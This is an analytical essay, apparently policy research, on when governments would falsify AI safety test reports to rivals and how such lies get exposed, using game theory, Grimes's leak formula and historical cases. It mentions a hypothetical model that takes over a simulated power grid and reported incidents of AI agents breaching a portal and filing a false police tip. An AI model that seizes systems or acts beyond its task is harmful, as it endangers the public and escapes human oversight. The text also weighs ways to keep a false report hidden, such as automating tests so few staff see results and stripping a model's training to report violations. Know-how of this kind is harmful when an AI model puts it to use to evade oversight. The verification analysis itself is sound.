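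A better detector can even lead to more lying. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) analyzes a sender that commits in advance to a lying rate. Applied to AI reports, its numerical example has a third of models safe, and the recipient accepts a model whenever it is at least as likely to be safe as dangerous. With no detection, the sender does best by reporting every safe model and half of the dangerous ones as "passed". A "passed" model is then safe half the time, which is just enough for the recipient to accept it.

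If the recipient can recognise 20% of lies and nothing else changes, a "passed" report that it doesn't recognise as a lie is now right 56% of the time. That is more trust than the sender needs, so the sender can lie more often until trust falls to the level it needs.

| Chance of detecting a lie | Dangerous models reported as "passed" | Dangerous models the recipient accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
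| 20% | 63% | 50% |
| 40% | 83% | 50% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |

In every row, the recipient makes the right decision two thirds of the time, which is no better than if it rejected every model without reading the reports. Better detection helps the recipient only above 50%, because by then the sender is already lying about every dangerous model and can't lie more often to compensate.

This analysis assumes that the sender does not mind being caught and that it can commit itself to a lying rate, and both assumptions matter a lot. Governments don't usually make such commitments, and a ministry that has promised itself to lie only half the time will be tempted to lie every time. The results are more complicated when the commitment binds only with some probability. If it binds a third of the time in the same example, the recipient benefits from better detection until the chance of detection reaches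 25%. The recipient's payoff then falls back to what it would be without any detection, and stays there until the chance reaches 50%.

In some versions of the model, detection is useless at any strength. In one, the sender may answer vaguely, and the statement "the AI model is either safe or dangerous" never sets off a lie detector. In another, there are three or more possible states of the world, so learning that a statement is false no longer reveals the truth. With a small rate of false alarms, the recipient still gains nothing from weak detection.

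Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, look more closely at imperfect detectors when the sender makes no commitment. They find that a detector designed to catch most lies, even if it raises more false alarms, encourages more honesty than one designed to avoid false alarms. They also find that the liar is sometimes better off when the detector is very accurate.

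Early detection can still deter a sender if being disbelieved is enough to leave it worse off. Dziuda and Salas studied this in 2018, with a fixed chance of detection and a sender that can't commit itself. Min and Ederer cite Dziuda and Salas's finding that detection reduces lying. The reason is easiest to see with more than two levels of safety. A government whose model is moderately safe could claim that it is very safe, but if the rival catches the lie, it will probably assume the model is very unsafe, and the government would have done better to tell the truth. A government whose model really is very unsafe isn't deterred in this way, because getting caught only leads the rival to believe what an honest report would have told it.

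Shared interests can help for a similar reason. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) models a sender and recipient who partly want the same thing, and shows that complete honesty is possible even when the chance of detecting a lie is below one half. But two governments that both fear an accident may still share few interests when one wants the other to accept a profitable launch.

Neither mechanism reaches the state with the worst results and the most to gain from hiding them, which is the one an analyst worries about most. A penalty can. If a caught liar pays L whether the rival catches the lie early or late, and the gain is one-off, the two kinds of detection combine into

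(1 − d)B ≤ dL + (1 − d)wL.

If λ = 0.1, adding a 20% chance of early detection lowers the required penalty from 1.5 to about 1.1 times the gain for a state with r = 0.05, and from 4 to 2 times the gain for one with r = 0.3. Early checks are therefore most valuable against impatient governments, which are the hardest to deter with the prospect of a slow leak. The calculation somewhat overstates the value of early checks, because a rival that has not yet suffered from the lie may punish it less.

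### Why nobody checks a trusted report

The chance of detection has been a fixed number so far, but checking takes money and scarce specialists. If nobody makes a claim falsely, it is not worth checking, as in Sadakane and Tam's example, so a sender whose reports are always trusted can lie safely. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, in which an inspector chooses how often to check and the other side chooses whether to break the rules.

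Suppose the recipient initially thinks the results are 60% likely to be good and accepts any "passed" report it does not check. A check costs c and always reveals a lie early enough to stop a dangerous launch, which saves the recipient 10c. Checking is then worth the money only if at least 10% of "passed" reports are lies. If fewer are, the recipient checks none of them and a state with bad results gains by lying, but if more are, the recipient checks them all and catches every lie. The only stable outcome is for exactly 10% of "passed" reports to be false, which requires a state with bad results to lie one time in six, so q = 1/6.

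If a check costs a hundredth of what it saves, q falls to about 1.5%. Cheaper checks reduce lying, but as long as a check costs anything, some lying must remain for checking to be worthwhile.

The larger the penalty for lying, the fewer reports the recipient needs to check. It must check just often enough to leave the liar indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so (1 − k)B = kL, where k is the share of reports checked, B is the gain from an undetected lie and L is the penalty. If the penalty is 1.5 times the gain, the recipient checks 40% of reports, and if it is 4 times the gain, 20%. The lying rate depends instead on the cost of a check and how much a check saves, so a treaty that doubled the sanctions for lying would let the recipient's inspectors work less without making the reports more honest.

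Shaver (2025), in *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification*, finds the same dependence in a richer model, where the sender does not know how burdensome a check is for the recipient. Every equilibrium in which messages have influence involves some lying. Sender types above a threshold tell the truth, and those below it lie by copying them. In an example with three equally likely types, the chance of a check approaches 100% as the burden of checking approaches zero, yet the lowest type keeps lying. If that type stopped lying, the recipient would stop checking, and the sender would then want to lie again.

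Townsend's parties avoid this problem by agreeing on the audit rule in advance. If a recipient could commit to checking slightly more than 20% of reports when the penalty is 4 times the gain, no state with bad results would gain by lying. But the recipient would then have to keep paying for checks that never find a lie, and its finance ministry would eventually question the expense. A treaty that fixes the number of audits or an inspectorate with its own budget could help.

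Exposure that needs no decision by the recipient is just as likely when the recipient trusts the report. For example, an engineer may reveal the falsehood out of conscience, or a model may cause an accident that reveals it. Exposure through intelligence work becomes less likely, because a service that comes to believe the reports will move its people to other targets. When estimating λ for this purpose, an analyst should count only the exposure that would still happen if everybody believed the reports.

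### When bigger lies cost more

A ministry that reports a score can also choose how much to exaggerate it. If the penalty is the same for any exposed lie, small exaggerations are the easiest to deter because they gain the ministry the least. In practice, the penalty probably rises with the size of the lie, since a rival will react less strongly to a score that was off by one point than to an invented test.

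Suppose the gain rises steadily as the ministry lowers the reported success rate, while the penalty on exposure rises with the square of the understatement. The first point of understatement then brings a gain and adds almost no penalty, so the state always does better by understating somewhat. The best amount for the state is inversely proportional to w. If a state with λ = 0.1 and r = 0.05 would understate its score by 3 points, one with the same λ and r = 0.3 would understate it by 8. A true result of 12 successes in 100 would be reported as 9 in the first case and 4 in the second.

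This calculation assumes that the rival believes the reported number. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, works out what happens when it doesn't. The sender in that model faces a penalty that grows faster and faster with the distance between the claim and the truth. The penalty can represent random audits after the fact, the effort of falsifying records or a dislike of lying. Nearly every sender exaggerates, and the recipient expects this and discounts every claim. A sender that told the exact truth would look worse than it is, so even senders that fool nobody exaggerate.

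But no ministry can report fewer than zero successes, so the ministries with the safest models all report zero, and the recipient can't tell their models apart. In Kartik's main case, some of this bunching remains however severe the consequences of lying are, although claims get close to the truth as the consequences become more severe. An analyst can therefore learn a fair amount from a report of 4 successes after correcting for the usual exaggeration, but a report of 0 could come from a range of models.

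Some of Kartik's costs, such as the work of forging test logs, do not depend on exposure. If that work costs F, the condition for deterring a false report with a one-off gain becomes B ≤ F + wL. Even an impatient state does not discount F, because it bears F immediately, so F helps deter the states that the distant penalty deters least. If forging the logs costs 40% of the gain, the penalty needed to deter a state with λ = 0.1 and r = 0.3 drops from 4 times the gain to 2.4 times.

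A state that finds an outright lie too risky may tell a deniable one instead. *The Way People Lie in Markets* reports an experiment with a repeated game in which the other side could detect some lies afterwards, while others remained deniable. When players had a reputation to build, they replaced detectable lies with deniable ones rather than simply becoming honest.

The ministry with 12 successes has the same option. Suppose that writing "testing raised no serious concerns" would bring it half as much as the false score, with no risk of exposure. With λ = 0.1 and r = 0.05, a penalty of only three quarters of the gain from the false score is then enough to make it drop that score. But it will switch to the vague sentence rather than report the 12 successes, however large the penalty for exposed lies. To change that, the rival would have to stop rewarding the vague sentence.

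## Estimating how likely exposure is and how soon it would come

All of those calculations needed a value for the exposure rate λ, but nobody has collected a sample of false AI safety reports and recorded how long each one went unexposed. An analyst has to estimate the rate from the ways evidence could arrive: foreign intelligence, people who decide to talk, leaked files, accidents, and new tests by outsiders after a company releases its model.

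The ministry lied when it reported that version 4.1 took over the simulated grid in 2 of 100 attempts, since the true number was 12. Only evidence that bears on that number can expose the lie, and much of what intelligence services are best at finding has no bearing on it.

### Intelligence services

A rival's intelligence service might intercept the testers' messages, break into the computers that hold the logs, or recruit someone who has read them. None of this requires the sender's consent, which Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list among the advantages of intelligence work in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They also note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

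How soon an intelligence service gets the logs depends mostly on the access it already has. A source inside the testing institute could copy them within days, whereas a service that starts from nothing may need years to place one. A service's chances probably fall once the testers have moved on to version 5 and someone has deleted the old files. Good counterintelligence lowers those chances throughout. A service that gets the logs may still keep quiet to protect its source.

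AI is making espionage easier in some ways and harder in others. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap, which should help anyone looking for logs. It also predicts a flood of disinformation and noise, and concludes that human sources will matter more. But counterintelligence services may be able to use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet those sources.

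Much of the published work on finding secret AI projects concerns computing capacity. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a data centre must be to escape outsiders' notice. They measure size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. If nobody tries to hide it, a centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents is still mostly detectable. It draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. At 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. At 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container.

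If owners try to hide their data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret ones of 10,000 to 100,000 units. They also cite chip records, which trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. These figures are rough. The 10,000-unit limit comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

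The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. In its scenario for an agreement between the United States and China, the two governments could track down an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). That would leave about 300,000 of 20.2 million chips unaccounted for. But in the scenario, both governments use the chip makers' customer records and send auditors into each other's data centres, and no such arrangement exists today.

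Neither estimate covers test results, because finding a data centre does not reveal how often the model inside took over the grid. A few servers in an ordinary office would probably provide enough computing power for the hundred attempts. The estimates are relevant to statements such as "we are not training any other large model". Even then, they give the amount of capacity that could stay hidden, not the chance per year of finding it.

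The chance of exposure can also change sharply over a project's life. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could hide a large data centre on the seabed only under demanding conditions. Rivals would have the best chance of noticing it during construction, by watching the few makers of suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. Finding it would be much harder once it was in place. Monitoring the electricity grid might not reveal a hidden data centre either, because a state might generate the power off the grid. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s would need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply.

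Searching for people carries over better to false reports. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that agencies start with the individuals and organisations most likely to do restricted research, and that they run sting operations to catch researchers willing to join a secret project. The rival's intelligence service can start more easily if the safety report names the institute that ran the tests.

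### People who know the real result

A secret gets harder to keep as more people know it, and large AI projects involve hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in three companies' technical papers: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The companies define contributors differently, and the lists probably leave out groups such as maintenance staff at data centres.

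These numbers are far too high for a false safety report. Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) mentions that investigators could interview people around a data centre, including air-conditioning technicians and hardware vendors. They would be good witnesses to a secret building, but they wouldn't know how often the model took over the grid.

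To expose the ministry, a person has to know both the real result and what the ministry told its rival. The engineers who saw 12 successes may never see a confidential letter between two governments, and the diplomats who delivered the letter may believe the figure in it. Perhaps twenty people know both. (Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of their employer's claims in confidence, which would enlarge this group.)

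A defector needs a country that will take them in, and a whistleblower needs someone safe to tell. Neither needs the sender's permission, although official whistleblowing channels work much better with it. The chance that someone talks doesn't have to fall over time, because people often speak up after a change such as leaving the company, quarreling with a superior, or seeing a model they had doubts about do harm.

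A careful government can do a lot to prevent exposure by confining the secret to a few people it has vetted and keeps under surveillance. Baker and colleagues see this as a serious weakness of every method that relies on staff.

### From a headcount to a rate

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, gives a formula for how fast a secret comes out. He developed it to show that a faked moon landing could not have stayed secret. In the formula, each of N people who know has the same small chance p per year of giving the secret away, deliberately or by accident, and a single leak is enough. The chance that all of them stay silent for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the exposure rate is

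λ = 1 − (1 − p)^N,

and the chance of exposure within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). For small groups, λ is almost exactly p × N, so doubling the number of people doubles the rate.

Grimes estimated p from three American scandals that insiders exposed: the PRISM internet surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service denied penicillin to men with syphilis; and unsound forensic work at the FBI. PRISM gives the lowest value, about 4 in a million per person per year, and the FBI case gives the highest, about 245 in a million. The table applies these two values to a group of twenty and to the three lists of contributors.

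| People who know | Exposure rate per year, low p | Exposure rate per year, high p | Exposed within ten years, low p | Exposed within ten years, high p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.008% | 0.5% | 0.08% | 4.8% |
| 287 | 0.12% | 6.8% | 1.2% | 49% |
| 529 | 0.22% | 12% | 2.1% | 70% |
| 1,254 | 0.51% | 26% | 5.0% | 93% |

With twenty people, even the high value gives an exposure rate of only half a percent a year. If this were the only way the lie could come out, the penalty would have to be about 11 times the gain to deter a state with a discount rate of r = 0.05, and about 62 times the gain to deter one with r = 0.3.

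The gap between the columns comes from the headcounts Grimes used, not from how discreet the two groups were. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the date when it did. PRISM and the FBI scandal both lasted six years on his count, which gives a rate of at least ln 2/6, or about 12% a year, for each group as a whole. He then divided that rate by the number of people who might have known, using all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency for PRISM and 500 laboratory staff for the FBI scandal. If only 500 people at the agency had known about PRISM, the two values of p would be identical instead of differing sixtyfold.

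Grimes deliberately chose high headcounts because they lower p, which favours the conspirators. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, points out that Grimes's applications count every employee of an organisation as a conspirator, although a small group inside it might have been enough. Ross adds that such arguments cannot rule out small conspiracies that never need new members. A ministry that hides one test result fits that description well.

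Grimes's choice of cases also pushes p up, because all three were exposed. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that nobody can say what share of secrets are exposed, because nobody can count the ones that are still secret. Grimes concedes that this might bias his estimates upward, but thinks his high headcounts more than make up for it. Nobody knows whether they do. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), one critic calls his input values "completely unsupportable", which is a fair objection to treating p as a measurement. The comparison between a group of twenty and a group of a thousand is less vulnerable to that objection, since it depends only on each additional person adding some risk.

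Hagen also argues that a secret often needs to last only until it has served its purpose, so a lie that comes out after the launch may still have succeeded. Hagen adds that people who talk are not always believed. Lloyd Jowers said he had played a small part in the killing of Martin Luther King and implicated government agencies. A civil jury agreed with him, but the government dismissed the story and the press paid little attention. A tester who says "it was 12" but has no logs would be in a similar position, so people talk more often than they expose anything.

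The original paper also had a mathematical mistake in its treatment of groups that shrink. In one example, the chance that a secret had come out by a given date rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell as the conspirators died, which is impossible, because a secret that has come out stays out. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced λt with the sum of the yearly rates up to time t. (Even the corrected formula never allows a rate above 100% a year, so a secret known to everyone on Earth would take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. For small groups, this makes no difference.)

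The corrected formula is useful when a lie becomes less likely to be exposed as time passes. Suppose the exposure rate starts at 10% a year and halves every five years, as staff lose interest and files disappear. The lie then has only a 51% chance of ever coming out, whereas at a steady 10% it would come out eventually. Compared with the steady rate, the falling rate raises the penalty needed to deter a state with r = 0.05 from 1.5 to 2.5 times the gain, and a state with r = 0.3 from 4 to 5.2 times.

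### Leaked files

A leaked file can expose the lie even if nobody decides to speak out. An employee may attach the wrong document to an email, or criminals may steal a company's archive and post it online. The logs would show the 12 successes, and related messages might show that officials knew. The risk grows with the number of copies and lasts as long as any copy exists.

The main weakness of leaked files is that the state can call them forgeries. This defence gets stronger as convincing fakes become easier to make, so a leak is much more damaging if other evidence, such as a witness or a retest, supports it.

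Internal material can change an expert's view even when nobody has lied. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review came out about three months after the date the claim applied to, and METR had seen material that a rival government would have to steal.

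### Accidents

If version 4.1 took over part of a real power grid, that wouldn't prove the ministry lied, since a model that succeeds in 2 attempts out of 100 will also succeed now and then. If real attempts go roughly as the tests did, a single attempt is six times as likely to succeed if the model's success rate is 12% than if it is 2%. A success should therefore make the rival suspicious, but it wouldn't convince anyone who wanted to believe the report.

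An accident matters mainly because it leads regulators to ask for the logs and may lead engineers who had kept quiet to speak. But someone must first notice the accident and trace it to the model, which may be impossible without the company's help. The chance of an accident depends on how much people use the model, so it is small while the model stays in a laboratory, grows as customers adopt it, and ends when the company withdraws it.

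Two company cases from 2026 give some idea of how long exposure takes. An OpenAI agent breached the Australian Medicare portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police had received the tip, but it had been marked as spam, so the victim of an accident may hold the evidence without recognising it.

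Delays of two or three months are probably too short to use as a general estimate. An accident from the summer of 2026 that takes two years to come out cannot be in anyone's sample yet, so only the quick cases are visible. Both companies also eventually disclosed what had happened, and neither had assured a rival government that it could not happen. A ministry hiding bad test results has good reason to disclose them later.

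### Retesting a released model

Foreign testers could expose the lie fastest if the company publishes the model's weights, because they could then download version 4.1 and repeat the grid test without anyone's permission. If the model's true success rate is 12%, a new test of 100 attempts will produce more than 5 successes about 98% of the time, compared with the 2 that the ministry reported.

Governments already run tests like this. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, one of which had come out about six weeks earlier. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), another of the three complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with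 8% for the American models tested. The evaluation shows that a state can get precise figures on a rival's model within weeks of its release, although it did not check a claim by the Chinese government.

If foreign testers expose the report, they will probably do so in the first few months after the model's release. They are keenest to examine a model when it is new, and if several teams have found nothing wrong, another team is unlikely to. A bad result also shows that the report was false only if the retest is comparable to the original test. The company may have changed the model between the test and the release, or the foreign testers may have used better tools. A rival government also has its own reasons to publish bad results, so other countries may want a neutral team to reproduce them.

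If the company keeps the model's weights secret, outsiders can test the model only through an interface the company controls, and they cannot test it at all if it is used only internally. The government that sent the report often has some say in these decisions, and if it lied about the model, it has a strong reason to stop the company from publishing the weights. An analyst should therefore trust a report more if the company has already committed to publishing the weights, and should be suspicious if the company cancels that plan soon after the report arrives.

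### Adding the rates together

Any one route to exposure is enough to reveal the lie, so if the routes are independent, their rates add up. The figures below are invented, except in the row for people who talk, which applies Grimes's high value of p to twenty people who know of the lie for the military model and forty for the commercial one.

| Yearly exposure rate from | Military model, never released | Commercial model, weights secret |
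|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence | 2% | 3% |
| People who talk | 0.5% | 1% |
| Leaked files | 0.5% | 1% |
| Accidents | 0.5% | 3% |
| Outside testing | 0% | 4% |
| Total | 3.5% | 12% |

For a state with r = 0.05, the required penalty is 2.4 times the gain for the military model and 1.4 times for the commercial one. For a state with r = 0.3, it is 9.6 times the gain for the military model and 3.5 times for the commercial one. As before, the exposure rates should include only exposure that would happen even if the rival believed the report, and only risks that the sender knows about.

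If the company publishes the weights, the retest is better modeled as a single event soon after release than as a yearly rate. If D is the chance that the retest exposes the lie, the expected penalty is L × (D + (1 − D)w), where w = λ/(λ + r) now covers only the other ways the lie could be exposed. Suppose D is 60% and the rates for those other ways add up to 8% a year. The required penalty then drops to about 1.2 times the gain for the state with r = 0.05 and 1.5 times for the one with r = 0.3. Publishing the weights, like early detection, makes the most difference when the government is impatient.

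Adding the rates can exaggerate the total. An analyst might count the same event twice, for example by entering a defector who brings the logs to a foreign intelligence service both as intelligence and as a person who talks. A later leak also adds nothing to the total if an accident has already exposed the lie.

The rates also tend to be high or low together, because a state that watches its staff closely makes it harder for spies, whistleblowers and thieves to expose the report. Suppose the analyst thinks the state is equally likely to be secretive, with a total rate of 1% a year, or leaky, with 19%. The chance of exposure within ten years is then 47%, whereas a steady rate of 10%, the average of the two, would give 63%. The chance is lower because most of the risk comes from the possibility that the state is leaky, in which case exposure would often happen well before the ten years were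 over.

The state probably has a good idea of whether it is leaky or secretive. With r = 0.05, a penalty of 1.3 times the gain is enough to deter the leaky state, but deterring the secretive one takes a penalty of 6 times the gain. If the actual penalty is twice the gain, the leaky state tells the truth and the secretive one lies. An analyst who used the average exposure rate of 10% would wrongly conclude that neither would lie.

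The estimate should also change as years pass without exposure. If the report was false and has gone unexposed for ten years, the chance that the state is the leaky kind has fallen from 50% to about 14%, and the expected exposure rate for the following year has fallen from 10% to about 3.6%. So a lie that has gone unexposed for its first few years is likely to stay unexposed for much longer.

### Fewer people to keep quiet

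Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number of people who work on AI development and so weaken every method that depends on staff. They expect some people to remain, such as managers, data centre builders and maintenance staff, and people who oversee the models' use, but few of them would learn a test result. AI agents can run the attempts at the grid test, grade them and draft the summary, so that only a handful of people ever see the number 12. If the group that could expose the ministry shrinks from twenty people to four, the rate of exposure by people who talk falls from 0.5% a year to 0.1%, using Grimes's high value of p.

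Automation may make leaked files more revealing, since agents can record everything they do and a single copied folder might contain a record of the whole test. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government that wanted to lie could have someone remove that training, but that would add one more person who could leak information.

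## Comparing the estimate with false state reports that later came out

The exposure rates of 3.5% a year for the military model and 12% for the commercial one came mostly from invented figures. At 3.5%, a false report stays hidden for 29 years on average, and at 12%, for about eight. The time that comparable falsehoods lasted provides a rough check on these rates. In each of the four cases below, a government gave others false information about activities under its control, the recipients could not properly check it at the time, and the evidence against it came out later.

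### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans the development and production of biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined it and told the other members that it was complying, but about a year after signing it had started a huge expansion of its weapons work through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* puts Biopreparat's staff at 50,000, at 52 sites. Most of them probably knew only about their own part of the work. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) counts 1,000 to 2,000 experts on deadly pathogens among the scientists, who must have had a fair idea what the work was for.

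In 1979, an accident nearly exposed the programme. Anthrax killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence analysts suspected an accidental release from a weapons facility. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long argued for a ban on biological weapons, to look at the evidence. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, Meselson was sceptical because he doubted the reliability of the sources, which were mostly second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. The analysts were right, but no government in Moscow admitted it for 13 years.

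The lie came out in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, asked for asylum at the British embassy while visiting Paris. The convention had been in force for about fourteen and a half years. According to FAS, he revealed a programme ten times larger than British and American intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992 and gave more details. The public learned much later than the governments did, and a British newspaper first named Pasechnik in 1994.

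Even after a defector of this rank came forward, the Soviet Union did not quickly confess. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, a set of Kremlin papers that the National Security Archive published in 2010, shows the Soviet leadership debating the cover-up while it rebuffed American and British protests. The papers include a May 1990 memo on the programme from Politburo member Lev Zaikov to Mikhail Gorbachev. The admission came only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, when Boris Yeltsin, who had been the party boss in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, told George H. W. Bush that the American allegations were true. The Russian government later retracted the admission and, as FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes, took the official position that the Soviet Union had never had an offensive programme.

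### Soviet whaling

From 1948 until well into the 1970s, the Soviet Union also sent false catch figures to the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics, which kept the records for the International Whaling Commission (IWC). *Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2014) estimates that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them. In the Southern Hemisphere, the fleets killed more than 48,000 humpbacks but reported only 2,710.

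*Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) describes how the whaling fleets falsified their catch records, based largely on interviews with former whalers and biologists. The crew filled in a form called a "whale passport" for each animal, with its species, sex, length and the place of the kill. An official on each factory ship, the Engineer of Whaling, then went through the records with the ship's inspector, and they deleted whales of protected species or relisted them as legal ones. If a whale was slightly below the minimum length, they might add half a metre or a metre to its recorded length. The Ministry of Fisheries coordinated the fleets' figures before they went abroad. The true figures were kept in secret reports, because the state needed them for research and administration.

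Thousands of people could see that something was wrong. Each of the two largest fleets had more than a thousand people, and seven fleets were at sea in the mid-1960s, so perhaps 5,000 people at a time were catching or processing whales that would not appear in any report. On the way home, officers told the crew what to answer if anyone asked about the catch. In foreign ports, sailors went ashore in groups of three or four that included an officer or a party member. Yuri Mikhalev, a biologist on one of the ships, complained to the authorities with some colleagues. *A Whale of a Deception* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2009) reports that the authorities responded by stopping his pay for eight months.

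There were clues outside the Soviet Union too. In 1962, Soviet scientists returned two numbered metal tags, which they said came from a sperm whale and a fin whale, but IWC records showed that researchers had fired both tags into humpbacks. Three years later, the Australian biologist Graeme Chittleborough calculated that known catches were far too small to explain how many humpbacks were dying. He concluded that someone was killing humpbacks illegally, and cited the two tags. Nobody at the IWC followed this up. Ivashchenko and Clapham think many people there knew about the illegal whaling, though probably not its scale. In 1954, Norway had proposed putting international observers on whaling ships, but the Soviet Union helped delay the scheme until 1972.

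The truth came out through a chance remark. In 1992, a South African biologist complained that he had too few right whale foetuses to study. An American colleague, Robert Brownell, mentioned this to Alexey Yablokov, Yeltsin's science adviser. Yablokov offered data on several hundred, although whalers had supposedly left the species alone since 1935. He told a conference in Texas the full story in December 1993, 45 years after the illegal catches began. Former Soviet biologists then helped to correct the record. One of them, Dmitriy Tormosov, had secretly kept more than 57,000 whale passports that the rules required him to destroy.

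Nobody faced serious consequences, since the Soviet Union and its whaling fleets were gone by then. But the false figures had already done damage. They overstated the number of male sperm whales caught in the North Pacific and understated the number of females. The IWC therefore lowered the minimum length to encourage whalers to take the smaller females instead of males, when the Soviet fleets were already killing those females in large numbers.

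### Iraq's declarations from 1991 to 1995

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its biological weapons and give them up. Iraq declared in April 1991 that it had none. It later admitted to a small defensive research programme with a staff of ten, and still claimed this in March 1995. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), a report by the inspectors, Iraq had produced thousands of litres of anthrax and botulinum toxin. The report gives staff numbers for only a few sites, such as 18 people at Al Salman and eight at Taji. Probably a few hundred people knew at least part of the truth, counting those at the other factories and those who filled and moved the weapons.

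UN inspectors had worked out much of what Iraq was hiding before August 1995, when General Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Accounts of this case often give him the credit instead. In autumn 1994, the inspectors tried to account for all the growth media (nutrients for growing bacteria) that Iraq had bought. Iraq had imported 42 tonnes before 1991, and the inspectors found 22 tonnes unused, according to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*. Ten people doing defensive research were unlikely to have needed the other 20 tonnes. The review also strengthened the inspectors' suspicion that a factory called Al Hakam was making biological agents. The Iraq Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the 2003 war, quotes their firm conclusion that Iraq's declarations were fundamentally wrong.

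On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced large quantities of two agents. It still denied putting them into weapons, and repeated the denial in a formal declaration on 4 August. Kamel fled Baghdad on 7 August. Ten days later, Iraq withdrew the declaration and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. The head of the inspectors met Kamel only after that, so Iraq had evidently confessed because of what it expected him to say. It blamed him for hiding the programme from everyone else.

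The inspectors exposed the programme, and the weapons came to light through the defection. The government made its admissions in stages, and the early ones went little further than what the inspectors could already show. Inspectors who read a draft of the August declaration found that it left out just the information that would have pointed to weapons or to the army. If a government caught misreporting an AI test admits to part of the misreporting, the admission is best treated as a minimum.

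Iraq was also under far more scrutiny than any AI developer. By October 1995, the biological inspectors were monitoring 79 sites. They had made more than 150 visits in six months, often without notice, and had 22 cameras running at three sites. Iraq was under sanctions and an oil embargo that it badly wanted lifted. Sanctions continued after the confession, and the inspectors demanded new declarations. They also had to reopen their accounts of Iraq's chemical weapons, because Iraq had declared its biological bombs and warheads as chemical ones.

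### Iraq's true denial in 2002

In December 2002, Iraq again declared to the United Nations that it had no stocks of biological or chemical weapons. The United States and Britain did not believe it, and invaded three months later. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country afterwards, found some chemical munitions from before 1991 but no stockpiles. The denial had been essentially true, so the gaps in Iraq's accounts, which had looked like evidence of hidden weapons, were a false alarm (apparent evidence of lying when the report is true).

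Iraq had made the denial very hard to confirm. In 1991, it destroyed many of its weapons in secret, which broke the UN's rules and left few records. Iraqi officials said that the order to destroy the biological weapons was oral and that nobody could recall the exact date. Iraq also claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles, when it had destroyed 83, to hide that it had been making missile engines itself. In 1999, the inspectors reported that they could not draw up a balance for the biological programme because they had no firm figures for what Iraq had made or destroyed (United Nations, 1999).

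After all this, it was reasonable to give Iraq's denial no weight, because an Iraq with hidden stocks would almost certainly have denied having them. The lying rate q was therefore close to 1. But the denial wasn't evidence that Iraq had stocks either, so an analyst who put the chance of stocks at 60% before the declaration should have kept it there afterwards.

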